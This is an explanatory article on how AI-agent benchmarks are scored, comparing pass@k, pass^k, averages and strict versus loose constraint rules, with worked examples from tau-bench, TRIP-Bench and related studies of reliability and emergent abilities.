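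On a large benchmark, even an avg@k curve based on the first k runs tends to be nearly flat, which people can easily mistake for a sign that the agent is consistent. Suppose two agents each attempt 1,000 tasks. The steady agent always passes the same 500 and fails the other 500, while the erratic agent has a 50% chance of passing each task.

| Agent | Expected avg@1 | Expected avg@4 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
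|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Erratic | 50% | 50% | 93.8% | 6.3% |

The erratic agent's avg@1 would typically differ from 50% by about 1.6 points, and its avg@4 by about 0.8 points. Its curve would look almost as flat as the steady agent's, even though it has a 50% chance of passing any given task on each run. A flat avg@k curve therefore shows that the average has little noise, but not that the agent behaves the same way each time, so it helps to plot pass@k next to the average, as *TRIP-Bench* does.

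The choice of k is separate from the choice of scoring rule. If one violation per run were acceptable, the same 16 runs would have a pass@4 of 100% and a pass^4 of 50%. A reported pass@4 is therefore incomplete without the rule for what counts as a pass.

### The τ-bench experiment

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 as part of τ-bench, which they built at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. The benchmark has 115 tasks set at an online shop and 50 at an airline. In each task, the agent serves a simulated customer and is given a policy document and tools for reading and changing the shop's or airline's database.

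In one task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she can't do both, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. To pass, the agent must return the bottle, change nothing else, and include both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64, in its messages.

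The score for a run is all-or-nothing:

r = r_action × r_output

r_action is 1 if the final database exactly matches the correct one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. An agent that returns the bottle but never mentions 41.64 gets zero. The conversation itself can go any way the customer and agent like. This makes the check cheap and objective, but it can be too generous. As Yao and colleagues point out, an agent could pass after making the return without asking for the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires.

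An exact match is fair only if each task has a single correct ending, so the researchers checked for ambiguous instructions. They ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the tasks it rarely or never passed. In the main experiment, they set the agent's temperature to 0 and the simulated customer's to 1. Pass^k therefore partly measured how well the agent handled changes in the customer's wording.

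GPT-4o was the best of the 12 models tested. It passed 61.2% of its runs on the retail tasks and 35.2% on the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks was under 25%, meaning it had less than a one-in-four chance of passing a randomly chosen task eight times in a row.

Some of that drop is arithmetic, since pass^k falls as k rises for any agent that sometimes fails. An agent with a 90% success rate on every task would have a pass^8 of only 43%, and it would need a 98.7% success rate to reach a pass^8 of 90%. A customer who makes a request once has a 61.2% chance of success, so the pass^8 result doesn't mean that three quarters of customers got bad service. It does show that a shop could rely on GPT-4o for only a small share of the kinds of request it receives.

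The failures Yao and colleagues studied help explain why they didn't want to give credit for retries. About a quarter of the failures were wrong decisions. In one, a customer wanted to exchange two items, and the policy allowed only one exchange, which could cover both. The agent exchanged one item straight away and then couldn't exchange the other. Each new run starts with a restored database, which wouldn't happen with a real customer.

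### What τ² and τ³ changed

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added 114 telecom-support tasks in which the customer also has tools. If a customer's mobile data has stopped working, the agent can change settings on the company's side, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode. The agent has to tell the customer what to do and find out whether it worked. A program then checks the final state, for example whether the phone has service.

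The new telecom tasks were hard for the models of the time. GPT-4.1 passed only 34% of its telecom runs, compared with 74% of its retail runs and 56% of its airline runs. When the agent could operate the phone itself, GPT-4.1's telecom score rose by 18 points and o4-mini's by 25, so guiding the customer accounted for much of the difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored around 49% on both the telecom and airline tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^k fell faster on the telecom tasks over four runs.

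Those telecom tasks are now close to solved. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. Scores this high leave little room for inconsistency. The chance that at least one of k runs fails is at most k times the chance that one run fails, so

pass^k ≥ 1 − k × (1 − pass@1)

An agent with a pass@1 of 99.3% must therefore have a pass^4 of at least 97.2%. At a pass@1 of 60%, the same formula gives a negative number, which is not a useful lower bound.

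Sierra released τ³-bench in March 2026, adding tests of voice agents and of agents that have to search a company's documents. ZenML's *LLMOps database* (2026) reports that voice agents completed 30% of tasks in August 2025 and 67% in April 2026. The release also made more than 75 fixes to the older retail and airline tasks, according to *MAD-OPD* (2026). Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known issues in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks. Old and new scores on the retail and airline tasks therefore aren't directly comparable.

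The document-search part is now the harder test. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes 97 tasks at a simulated bank with 698 documents. A task requires information from about 19 documents on average, and the agent can use some tools only after finding their names in the documents. The tasks also contain traps. In one, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending, so the agent has to handle the requests in the right order.

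In the March 2026 results, the best system passed 25.5% of its runs, and the highest pass^4 was 13.4%. Trouble finding documents explained only some of the failures. When the agents were given exactly the documents they needed, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, still passed only 39.7% of its runs, with a pass^4 of 26.8%.

Newer models do much better. Qwen3.8 Max leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* at 51.3%, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 less than a point behind. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) got 57.2% from Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest reasoning effort. They ran each of the 97 tasks four times. The model passed 40 tasks every time, 27 some of the time and 30 never, so its pass^4 was 40/97 (41.2%) and its pass@4 was 67/97 (69.1%).

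The 27 mixed tasks account for the whole gap between those two scores, because pass@k minus pass^k is always the share of tasks with mixed results when k equals the number of runs. Greater consistency alone would help this model only on those tasks. The 30 tasks it failed in all four runs probably require some ability or information that it lacks, though four failures per task aren't enough to prove it.

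The same experiment also shows that an agent's average can improve without the agent passing more tasks on every run. Chalef and colleagues gave weaker models written procedures compiled from Opus 5.5's successful runs on the same tasks. At low reasoning effort, Claude Haiku 5.5's average rose from 19.1% to 28.9%, but it still passed seven tasks on all four runs. That count rose in seven other combinations of model and effort.

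Average scores and pass^k can also rank agents differently. On the *Dev Set Leaderboard* of CAR-bench, another agent benchmark, GPT-5.2 has a slightly higher pass@1 than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.68 against 0.67) but a lower pass^3 (0.53 against 0.58). The difference in pass@1 is too small to mean much, and the difference in pass^3 is a stronger reason to prefer Opus 4.6 for repetitive work.

### Two variants

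Pass@k and pass^k require each run to be scored as a pass or a fail. For graded scores, the closest equivalent of pass^k is worst-at-k, the expected value of the lowest score among k runs. If every run scores either 0 or 1, worst-at-k equals pass^k. On the invented tasks, the agent's lowest partial-credit scores over four runs are 100%, 90%, 80% and 70%, so its worst-at-4 is 85%, compared with an average partial-credit score of 91.9%. Worst-at-k makes most sense when a very bad output does more harm than an imperfect one.

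Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026), in *SEATauBench*, divide pass^k by pass@1 to get a measure of robustness:

ρ^k = pass^k / pass@1

If the first run of a randomly chosen task passes, the ratio ρ^k is the probability that the next k − 1 runs of that task also pass. On the four invented tasks, ρ^4 is 25/43.75, or about 57%.

Because the ratio includes only tasks on which the agent has succeeded, a weak agent can score well. An agent that always passes one task in a hundred and never passes the others has a perfect ratio of 1. Nguyen and colleagues found a milder case when they translated τ²-bench into five Asian languages. With everything translated, Kimi-K2.5 had the highest pass@1 of the three models, at 0.61, but the lowest ρ^3, at 0.59. Qwen3-235B, the weakest of the three in English, had the highest ρ^3, at 0.63.

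The ratio can fall even when a model improves. With the written procedures, Claude Haiku 5.5 passed more runs, and the number of tasks it passed on every run stayed the same, yet its ρ^4 fell from 0.38 to 0.25 because the denominator grew. Pass^k is easier to interpret, and anyone who reports the ratio should also give pass@1.

### Common misreadings

Writers sometimes use "pass@3" for the average of three runs, which is avg@3. The two can differ widely. On the invented tasks, avg@3 is 41.7% and pass@3 is 68.8%. Readers can't tell from the number alone which one an author computed, so it helps to look for the formula, or at least a phrase like "averaged over three runs". Over the same runs, pass@k never falls as k grows, so a reported "pass@k" that does fall must be a different metric.

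A paper can misdefine pass^k in a similar way. Barres and colleagues describe it as "the fraction of k independent runs that succeed", which is an average. Their published curves fall as k increases, so they evidently computed pass^k correctly and only described it incorrectly.

Another misreading is that pass^k measures the chance of success on k different tasks. For an example airline agent that handles 70% of rebooking requests correctly, the blog post *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025) computes pass^3 as 0.7³, or 34.3%, and presents this as the chance that the agent gets three consecutive requests right.

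The agent has a 34.3% chance of getting three different requests right when they are picked at random, but that isn't pass^3. Suppose the agent always handles 70% of the airline's request types correctly and always fails on the other 30%. Its chance of getting three random requests right is still 34.3%, but its pass^3 is 70%, because it succeeds every time on the request types it can handle. The two figures agree only if every request is equally difficult for the agent. On the four invented tasks, pass^4 is 25%, but the agent never passed task D, so it never completed all four tasks.

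The post's reading of pass^k as "pass power k" may encourage people to raise a benchmark's overall average to the power k. Pass^k should instead be computed for each task and then averaged. Raising GPT-4o's 61.2% on τ-bench to the eighth power would give 2%, far below the pass^8 of just under 25% that Yao and colleagues measured, because some tasks were much easier for the model than others.

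## Why many constraints put first-try success far below pass@k

Suppose each task has 25 hard constraints and an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each one. The average run then breaks only 1.25 constraints, but just 28% of runs meet all 25. Over eight runs, the agent might succeed at least once on 93% of the tasks if its failures are random, but on as few as 28% if they recur on the same tasks.

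### From 95% of constraints to 28% of runs

Let q be the probability that a run meets any one constraint, and m the number of constraints. If the constraints are independent, breaking one makes a run neither more nor less likely to break another. The probability of meeting the first two is then q × q, the probability of meeting the first three is q × q × q, and so on, which gives

strict score = q^m

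With q = 0.95 and m = 25, the strict score is 0.95^25, or 27.7%.

The loose score requires the probability of each number of violations. There are C(m, v) ways to choose which v constraints a run breaks, so

P(v violations) = C(m, v) × (1 − q)^v × q^(m − v)

In the example, 27.7% of runs break no constraints, 36.5% break one, 23.1% break two, and 12.7% break three or more. A rule that allows up to two violations therefore passes 87.3% of runs. The same agent scores 95% if the benchmark gives partial credit, 87% if it allows up to two violations, and 28% if it allows none.

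An agent must be very reliable on each constraint to get a high strict score. To pass 90% of runs with 25 constraints, it needs q = 99.6%, which allows about one failure in 240 checks.

The formula can also be used to estimate how often a model meets each criterion from its overall pass rate. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of its attempts on *sudo L7*, where a task has about six required criteria on average. If the criteria were independent, a model that met each one 90% of the time would pass about 53% of attempts, since 0.90^6 is 0.53. This estimate is rough because the tasks have different numbers of criteria and the failures may be related.

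If some constraints are harder than others, the strict score is the product of their separate probabilities. For a given average, unequal probabilities make the product smaller. An agent that always meets 20 of the 25 constraints and meets each of the other five 75% of the time still averages 95%, but its strict score is 0.75^5, or 23.7%.

### When failures come together

Without the assumption of independence, the average alone says much less. The strict score can't exceed q, because a run that meets every constraint also meets any particular one. The chance of breaking at least one constraint can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is m(1 − q). Together these give

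max(0, 1 − m(1 − q)) ≤ strict score ≤ q

In the example, the strict score can be as low as 0 or as high as 95%. If 5% of runs break all 25 constraints and the rest break none, the strict score is 95%. If three quarters of runs break exactly one constraint and the rest break exactly two, the strict score is 0, even though every run would pass under a rule that allows two violations.

Clustered errors raise the strict score because breaking more constraints makes no difference in a run that has already failed. Suppose an agent misreads the request in one run out of five. In those runs it meets each constraint 79% of the time, and in the others 99%. It still meets 95% of constraints on average, but the strict score is 62% instead of 28%. The loose score falls from 87% to 81% because the misread runs break too many constraints to pass even the loose rule.

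Some published results allow a test of the independence assumption. *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) reports the share of its system's plans that met each of *TravelPlanner*'s eight commonsense rules on the 180 validation requests. Five of the rates are above 96%. The other three are 89.4% for using only places in the database, 89.3% for staying in the right city and 87.4% for respecting minimum stays. Multiplying all eight rates predicts that 66% of plans would meet every rule, but 73.6% did, which is well within the bounds of 61% and 87%.

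The violations in these plans therefore cluster to some extent, perhaps partly because some requests are more complicated than others. A three-day trip to one city can go wrong in fewer ways than a week in three cities, so the complicated requests probably account for more than their share of the violations.

### Constraints that pull against each other

Constraints can also conflict, so that meeting one makes another harder to meet. Suppose 60% of an agent's hotel choices fit the budget and 60% are close to the centre. If the two constraints were independent, 36% would satisfy both. If central hotels tend to be expensive, the share could be as low as 20%. Opening hours and routes can conflict too, because the shortest route between two museums may reach the second after it closes.

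*AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that control this difficulty directly. The agent receives a partly completed grid of 35 cells and must fill each empty cell by choosing from 25 candidates. Some constraints are local to one cell, and others are global, covering the whole grid.

In one task the grid is a course timetable. The course in one empty cell must cost at most 460 and have a difficulty of at most 4. The complete timetable must include at least 85 credits and cost at most 10,895. Of the 25 candidates for the cell, one is correct and 17 fail the local limits. The other seven are decoys, which satisfy the local limits but make the complete timetable break a global one.

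An agent that looked only at the local limits would have a one-in-eight chance of choosing correctly. The example timetable has five empty cells, and four of them have decoys: seven, five, two and one. Choosing at random among the candidates that satisfy the local limits would solve the whole task with probability

1/8 × 1/6 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/288

or about 0.35%, even though the agent would meet every local constraint.

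Yang and colleagues also tested three Qwen models on grids with 15 empty cells and varied only the number of decoys, from none to 25. Scores fell as the number of decoys rose, even though the numbers of empty cells and candidates stayed the same. The number of constraints can therefore be a poor guide to a task's difficulty. The agents had a tool for checking the global constraints, but it returned only yes or no, not which constraint was broken.

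Travel budgets create the same kind of conflict between days. Bui and colleagues found that on five-day trips, a planner that worked through the days in order satisfied the budget 98% of the time on day 1, 76% on day 3 and 42% on day 5. They attribute this to "constraint drift", in which the model attends less to the budget stated at the start as search results and notes pile up. That is plausible, but if the figures compare the running total with the budget, they would fall even for a model with perfect memory, because a trip that has gone over budget can't come back under it.

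The paper's own system, also called HiMAP-Travel, has one agent divide up the trip and others plan the individual days in parallel. A program keeps the running total and rejects any booking that would exceed the budget. On day 5, this system still satisfied the budget 91% of the time.

Overspending can also cause other violations. In a version without the agent that divides up the trip, the planner might spend 55% of the money on day 1 and then have to skip essential bookings. Such chains of failures affected 23.4% of cases, compared with 2.1% for the full system. The budget limit conflicts with the need for a complete plan, but several requirements can still fail together once the money runs out.

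The evidence on how success changes with the number of constraints is weaker. For requests with at least five constraints, Bui and colleagues report a pass rate of 36.8% for HiMAP-Travel and 2.1% for ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls. However, they give the same 36.8% for a different set of hard requests, so it isn't clear which set it belongs to. In their test-set results, which are more consistent, HiMAP-Travel passed 72.4% of easy requests, 56.3% of medium ones and 29.3% of hard ones. The difficulty measure combines the number of constraints, days and cities, so the decline can't be attributed to constraints alone.

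### From one run to eight

Return to the agent that meets each of 25 independent constraints 95% of the time. If it has the same 27.7% chance of passing on every run of every task, then

pass@8 = 1 − (1 − 0.277)^8 = 93%

pass^8 = 0.277^8 = 0.004%

The agent finds a fully valid answer to almost every task within eight runs, but almost never produces eight valid ones in a row. Its pass@8 is coincidentally close to its 95% partial-credit score. In the table, q stays at 95% while the number of constraints changes.

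| Constraints | Runs with at most two violations | Runs with none (pass@1) | Strict pass@8 | pass@8 divided by pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 95.0% | 100% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 98.8% | 59.9% | 99.9% | 1.7 |
| 25 | 87.3% | 27.7% | 92.6% | 3.3 |
| 50 | 54.1% | 7.7% | 47.3% | 6.1 |
| 100 | 11.8% | 0.6% | 4.6% | 7.8 |

The last column approaches 8 because, when p is small, two successes in the same eight runs are rare. Each run then adds nearly its full probability to the total, and pass@k is close to k × p. More exactly, for a single task,

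pass@k / p = 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)^(k−1)

Every term after the first grows as p falls, so any rule that makes passing harder also increases the ratio. The ratio is always between 1 and k.

The gap in percentage points does not keep growing with the ratio. For k = 8, it peaks at 65 points when p is about 26%, so the 25-constraint example is close to the largest possible gap. With 100 constraints the gap is only four points, because eight runs are too few to find many successes. Retrying can therefore help little in practice even when the ratio of pass@k to first-try success is large.

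The 93% depends on the failures being random from run to run. Suppose instead that the agent always passes 28% of the tasks and always breaks one or two constraints on the rest, perhaps because it never looks up a hotel's minimum stay. Its partial-credit score can still be 95%, and its pass@1 is still 28%. But its pass@8 and pass^8 are also 28%, so retrying doesn't help.

### When some tasks are harder than others

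Most agents fall between these extremes, with a different success rate on each task. Writing E for the average over tasks,

pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k]

pass^k = E[p^k]

For a given pass@1, differences between tasks lower pass@k and raise pass^k. The reason is easiest to see at k = 2, where

pass@2 = 1 − (1 − pass@1)² − Var(p)

pass^2 = (pass@1)² + Var(p)

Var(p) is the variance of the success rates across tasks. Greater variance lowers pass@2 by exactly as much as it raises pass^2. For larger k, it still lowers pass@k and raises pass^k, but by different amounts.

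The table compares four populations of tasks, arranged in two pairs. Both populations in a pair have the same pass@1. The last is the two-group population that Milletarì and Kundu use to show what an average leaves out.

| Success rates | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@8 | pass^2 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 on every task | 40% | 64% | 98.3% | 16% | 0.07% |
| 1 on 40% of tasks, 0 on the rest | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
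| 0.35 on every task | 35% | 57.75% | 96.8% | 12.25% | 0.02% |
| 0.2 on 75% of tasks, 0.8 on 25% | 35% | 51% | 87.4% | 19% | 4.2% |

In the two-group population, nearly all of the pass^8 comes from the easier tasks. The agent passes each of them eight times in a row with probability 0.8^8, or 16.8%, and they make up a quarter of all tasks, so they contribute 4.2 percentage points. The harder tasks add almost nothing to pass^8, but they make up nearly all the tasks that remain unsolved after eight runs.

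Retries in this population also become less useful as failures accumulate. The first run succeeds on 35% of tasks. A second run succeeds on 25% of the tasks that failed once, and a third on 21% of those that failed twice. The rate falls because the easier tasks have mostly succeeded already, leaving a harder set for later runs, even though each task's own success rate stays the same.

Benchmark designers can therefore change the gap between pass@1 and pass@k by choosing different tasks, without changing the agent. Comparing the gaps on two benchmarks shows which agent gains more from retries on those tasks, but not which is more erratic in general.

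### What happens at large k

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested models with up to 10,000 attempts per problem on mathematics and programming tasks, and up to 250 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems. It uses "coverage" for the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, which is equivalent to pass@k.

| Model (2024 or earlier) | Tasks | pass@1 | Coverage at the largest k |
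|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (k = 250) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests, competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (k = 10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH, mathematics problems | 0.27% | 57% (k = 10,000) |

These models are old and mostly very small, but the shape of their curves is still informative. Coverage kept rising over thousands of attempts. For most models and tasks, a formula of this kind fitted the results fairly well:

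pass@k ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b))

where a and b are positive numbers fitted to each model and benchmark. Models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways when k was on a logarithmic scale. To go from one level of coverage to a higher one, each model in a family needed to multiply its number of attempts by about the same factor.

The fitted formula implies that the unsolved share eventually falls like k^(−b), a power law, which is much slower than exponential decline. This is puzzling at first because the unsolved share is an average of curves that each fall exponentially. On any one problem, the probability that every attempt fails is (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1, the chance of 100 straight failures is about 0.003%.

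Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the difference by the spread of success rates. Using Brown and colleagues' data for Pythia models on 128 MATH problems, they confirmed that each problem's failure rate falls exponentially with more attempts. But a small share of the problems had success rates low enough to slow the rise of the average success rate. After k attempts, the agent has probably solved the tasks whose p is well above 1/k, while most of those with p well below 1/k remain, so the overall curve reflects how many tasks have success rates close to zero.

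A simple case is an agent whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its expected results are

pass@k = k / (k + 1)

so it has a pass@1 of 50%, a pass@9 of 90% and a pass@99 of 99%. Each extra nine takes about ten times as many runs. An agent with p = 0.5 on every task also has a pass@1 of 50%, but it reaches 99.8% after nine runs.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the unsolved share falls like k^(−b), and that the converse holds under mild conditions. The even spread is the case b = 1. With a smaller b, more tasks have very low success rates, so the unsolved share falls more slowly as k grows. If no tasks have very low success rates, coverage rises faster than any power law.

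An evaluator can use this result to forecast pass@k for values of k much larger than the number of runs, by estimating the distribution of success rates from a moderate number of runs. In tests on artificial data, this method estimated the exponent b with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the pass@k curve. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) instead derives a power-law decay from a statistical model of memorisation, so an evaluator can't tell from the curve's shape alone why some tasks are so hard for a model.

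High coverage can also be very weak evidence of ability. Brown and colleagues note that a model with some chance of writing every possible sequence would reach full coverage given unlimited attempts. For tasks with short answers, a modest number of attempts may be enough for high coverage. Random guessing on a four-option question has a pass@10 of 94%. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a pass@10,000 above 99.99%. In *AgentCE-Bench*, a grid with a single empty cell has 25 candidates, so random choice would have an 87% chance of solving it within 50 runs.

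A lucky guess is much less likely to pass a strict rule when there are many constraints. If random plans met each of 25 independent constraints half the time, only about one in 34 million would meet them all. A success within ten runs would be good evidence that the agent can do such a task, but almost no evidence that it knows the answer to a multiple-choice question.

Brown and colleagues checked whether correct answers came from sound reasoning by grading 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's solutions to school-level word problems. All 105 matched the official answer, and 96 used valid reasoning. On the five problems that the model got right at most 10% of the time, 11 of the 15 solutions were valid. One used faulty reasoning, and the other three matched an incorrect official answer.

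This suggests that that model's rare successes on those problems usually weren't guesses. It is less reassuring about Pythia-160M, a much weaker model whose coverage on harder mathematics rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. The benchmark checked only the final answers, and 10,000 attempts gave the model many chances to guess them.

### Why steady progress can look sudden

So far q has been fixed, but newer agents usually meet more constraints than older ones. With 25 independent constraints, the strict score responds very unevenly:

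| Constraints met (q) | 80% | 90% | 95% | 97% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict score | 0.4% | 7.2% | 27.7% | 46.7% | 77.8% |

An extra percentage point in q adds about a tenth of a point to the strict score when q is near 80%, but about 20 points when q is near 99%. Someone who saw only the strict scores of successive agents might think the agents had made no progress for years and then suddenly learned to plan.

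This effect is part of a long-running dispute about "emergent abilities", which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines as abilities that seem to be absent from smaller models and appear abruptly once models pass a certain size. Schaeffer and Koyejo, who both worked on the study of power laws, had argued in 2023, together with Miranda, that many of these jumps come from the choice of score. As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their case, an all-or-nothing score can appear to jump even if the probability of a correct step rises smoothly with scale. When they re-plotted the results with continuous measures, most of the curves were smooth, though they accepted that some real discontinuities might exist.

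Long answers behave much like tasks with many constraints, because an exact match requires every word or digit to be right. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey that disputes the argument, still describes this pattern in the original evidence, where the GPT-3 family's accuracy seemed to jump most sharply on tasks with longer answers.

Another kind of all-or-nothing score uses a cut-off. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a hidden ability that grows with the logarithm of a model's size, and a benchmark that reports only whether the ability exceeds a threshold. The reported result jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, even though the ability grows smoothly past it.

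Critics have replied with evidence that some sudden changes remain under continuous scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their results on 12 sets of tasks with their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On eight sets, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematics, performance was no better than random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

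Du and colleagues then re-scored the two sets of exam questions by the probability the model gave to the right answer, a continuous measure, and the threshold remained. The Brier score, a second continuous measure, also improved faster beyond the threshold, but it had already been improving before that point. They point out that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a model has got better at the task.

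They give good evidence that some abilities start to improve only after a model reaches a certain level, but they describe the improvement after that point as gradual.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trains models that differ only in their random starting conditions. On an addition task, the models fell into two groups, one much better than the other, even when scored on a continuous measure, the largest error on any single token of the answer. Like a strict score, this measure depends entirely on the weakest part of the answer, so an average over tokens would have been a harder test of the claim. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including vocabulary and word length, though again in small models.

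The survey objects more to the 2023 analysis itself. It argues that jumps remain on tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols, and that the test for a jump was too strict. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would not have counted as a jump.

Neither side's evidence settles the question for every ability. The replies make it hard to maintain that scoring causes all sudden improvements, but a jump in a strict score is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model, because steady progress would also produce a jump. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds up under different metrics, subsets of tasks and prompts, and if researchers can find a mechanism behind it. On a benchmark with hard constraints, the easiest first check is to plot the share of constraints met next to the strict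 score.

A jump caused by the scoring can still matter a great deal to users. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute concerns what a score means for mastery of the task as well as its mathematical form. A traveller who needs all 25 constraints met would find an agent with a strict score of 78% far more useful than one with 7%, even if q had risen smoothly from 90% to 99%. A developer has more reason to look at q, because an agent whose strict score has risen only from 0.4% to 7% has halved the number of constraints it breaks.

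## Gaps measured in agent benchmarks

On the medium-difficulty tasks of TRIP-Bench, GPT-5.2 passed 55% of the time under a loose scoring rule and 13% under a strict one. Both rules scored the same plans, so the 42-point gap comes entirely from the rules. On a set of business tasks scored by a single rule, GPT-5.4 passed 91% of the tasks at least once in 20 runs but only 25% in all 20, a gap due entirely to differences between runs.

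### The same plans under two rules

In TRIP-Bench, a simulated customer keeps revising a travel request. Shen and colleagues built the benchmark from records of more than 80,000 hotels and 400,000 restaurants in 40 cities. They used a program to generate the tasks and keep only those with plenty of options that satisfied the constraints. They also reviewed sample plans by hand, because parts that work separately don't always fit together in one trip.

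A plan must meet 12 general constraints, four on basic feasibility and eight on sound planning, as well as the customer's own. If F is the number of violations in each group, the two rules are

strict pass: F_feasibility = 0, F_soundness = 0 and F_user = 0

loose pass: F_feasibility = 0, F_soundness ≤ 2 and F_user ≤ 1

Under the loose rule, a plan with three violations can pass if two are unsound choices and one is an ignored request, but a plan that ignores two requests fails even if it is otherwise perfect.

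Besides the easy and medium tasks, there are four hard subsets, which differ in how the customer behaves. The table gives the loose score, then the strict score, in percent, for the three models with the best overall results, all with extended reasoning switched on.

| Tasks | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66 / 49 | 71 / 31 | 58 / 27 |
| Medium | 55 / 13 | 41 / 9 | 31 / 6 |
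| Hard: many small updates in a long conversation | 44 / 14 | 36 / 2 | 28 / 0 |
| Hard: impossible requests, later withdrawn | 18 / 0 | 14 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| Hard: vague wishes, clarified only on request or after a mistake | 20 / 0 | 26 / 0 | 22 / 0 |
| Hard: switching between two plans or merging them | 36 / 10 | 20 / 2 | 18 / 2 |
| Overall | 45.0 / 18.5 | 40.0 / 10.5 | 32.0 / 8.5 |

The overall figures give the easy and medium sets each twice the weight of a hard subset. GPT-5.2's strict score, for example, is (2 × 49 + 2 × 13 + 14 + 0 + 0 + 10) / 8 = 18.5. The loose scores of DeepSeek and Claude on easy tasks are calculated from their overall scores using the same weights. Scores move in steps of one point on the easy and medium sets and two points on the hard subsets, which would fit 100 tasks in each of the easy and medium sets and 50 in each hard subset.

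GPT-5.2's strict score is 18.5% overall and 49% on the easy tasks. The paper's discussion mistakenly gives 18.5% as the best strict score on the easy tasks.

The share of loose passes that are also strict passes falls quickly as the tasks get harder. On the easy tasks, about three quarters of the GPT-5.2 plans that passed the loose rule had no violations, compared with fewer than a quarter on the medium tasks. On two of the hard subsets, no plan by any model passed the strict rule. From the easy tasks to the medium ones, GPT-5.2's strict score drops by 36 points but its loose score drops by 11, so the loose score alone makes the medium tasks look only slightly harder. In the earlier example with 25 constraints, an agent also has a high loose score and a low strict score.

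The scoring rule also affects which model looks like the better buy. Shen and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-V3.2 comes close to GPT-5.2's loose score at about a tenth of the cost, and they recommend it for uses that can tolerate errors. If there are 400 tasks, the five-point difference in loose scores could easily be due to chance, but the eight-point difference in strict scores probably isn't. On the easy tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 has the higher loose score, but GPT-5.2's strict score is far higher.

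These models all date from before February 2026, so current ones would probably do better. Reasoning made a large difference for some models. Without it, GPT-5.2 scored 13.3% overall under the loose rule and 0.5% under the strict one. Gemini 3 Pro's scores hardly changed when reasoning was turned on, going from 18.0% to 20.0% under the loose rule and from 3.0% to 2.8% under the strict one.

Part of the difficulty comes from receiving the requirements over several messages. When DeepSeek-V3.2 received them all in one message, it did about ten points better on constraints that concern the whole trip, such as opening hours and the order of attractions. On local constraints, such as a hotel's cancellation policy, it did at least as well when requests came one at a time. This is probably because a late change to one day can upset the timing of others but doesn't affect a cancellation policy.

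### Lenient checks

A score can also be too high because the grader checks too little. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), which has 555 tasks in customer service, sales and similar work, gives an example. An agent ran a $15.50 checkout twice, leaving the customer's loyalty balance at 310 points instead of 155. The agent's reply, its actions and their order all passed, and only the check on the final records caught the error.

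Each task in CRM-Agent-Bench has its own list of checks, and a run passes only if it passes all of them. In 650 runs across 16 systems, the agent gave an acceptable reply but failed some other part of the task. Banerjee and colleagues also looked separately at tasks that prohibit something, such as changing another customer's records. The systems respected the prohibitions in 91.2% of those runs, as an agent that does nothing usually would, but met every requirement in only 66.8%.

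*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) finds a much larger difference on business tasks. Its benchmark, ThinkingBox-Bench, has 507 tasks set at five fictional companies: a shop, a hotel group, a car insurer, a bank and a consultancy. In a typical task, an employee asks for access to an application, and the agent has to look up the employee's role, obtain the right approval and update several records. A run passes only if the final database exactly matches the expected one. On 30 tasks, the agent's reply must also meet certain conditions.

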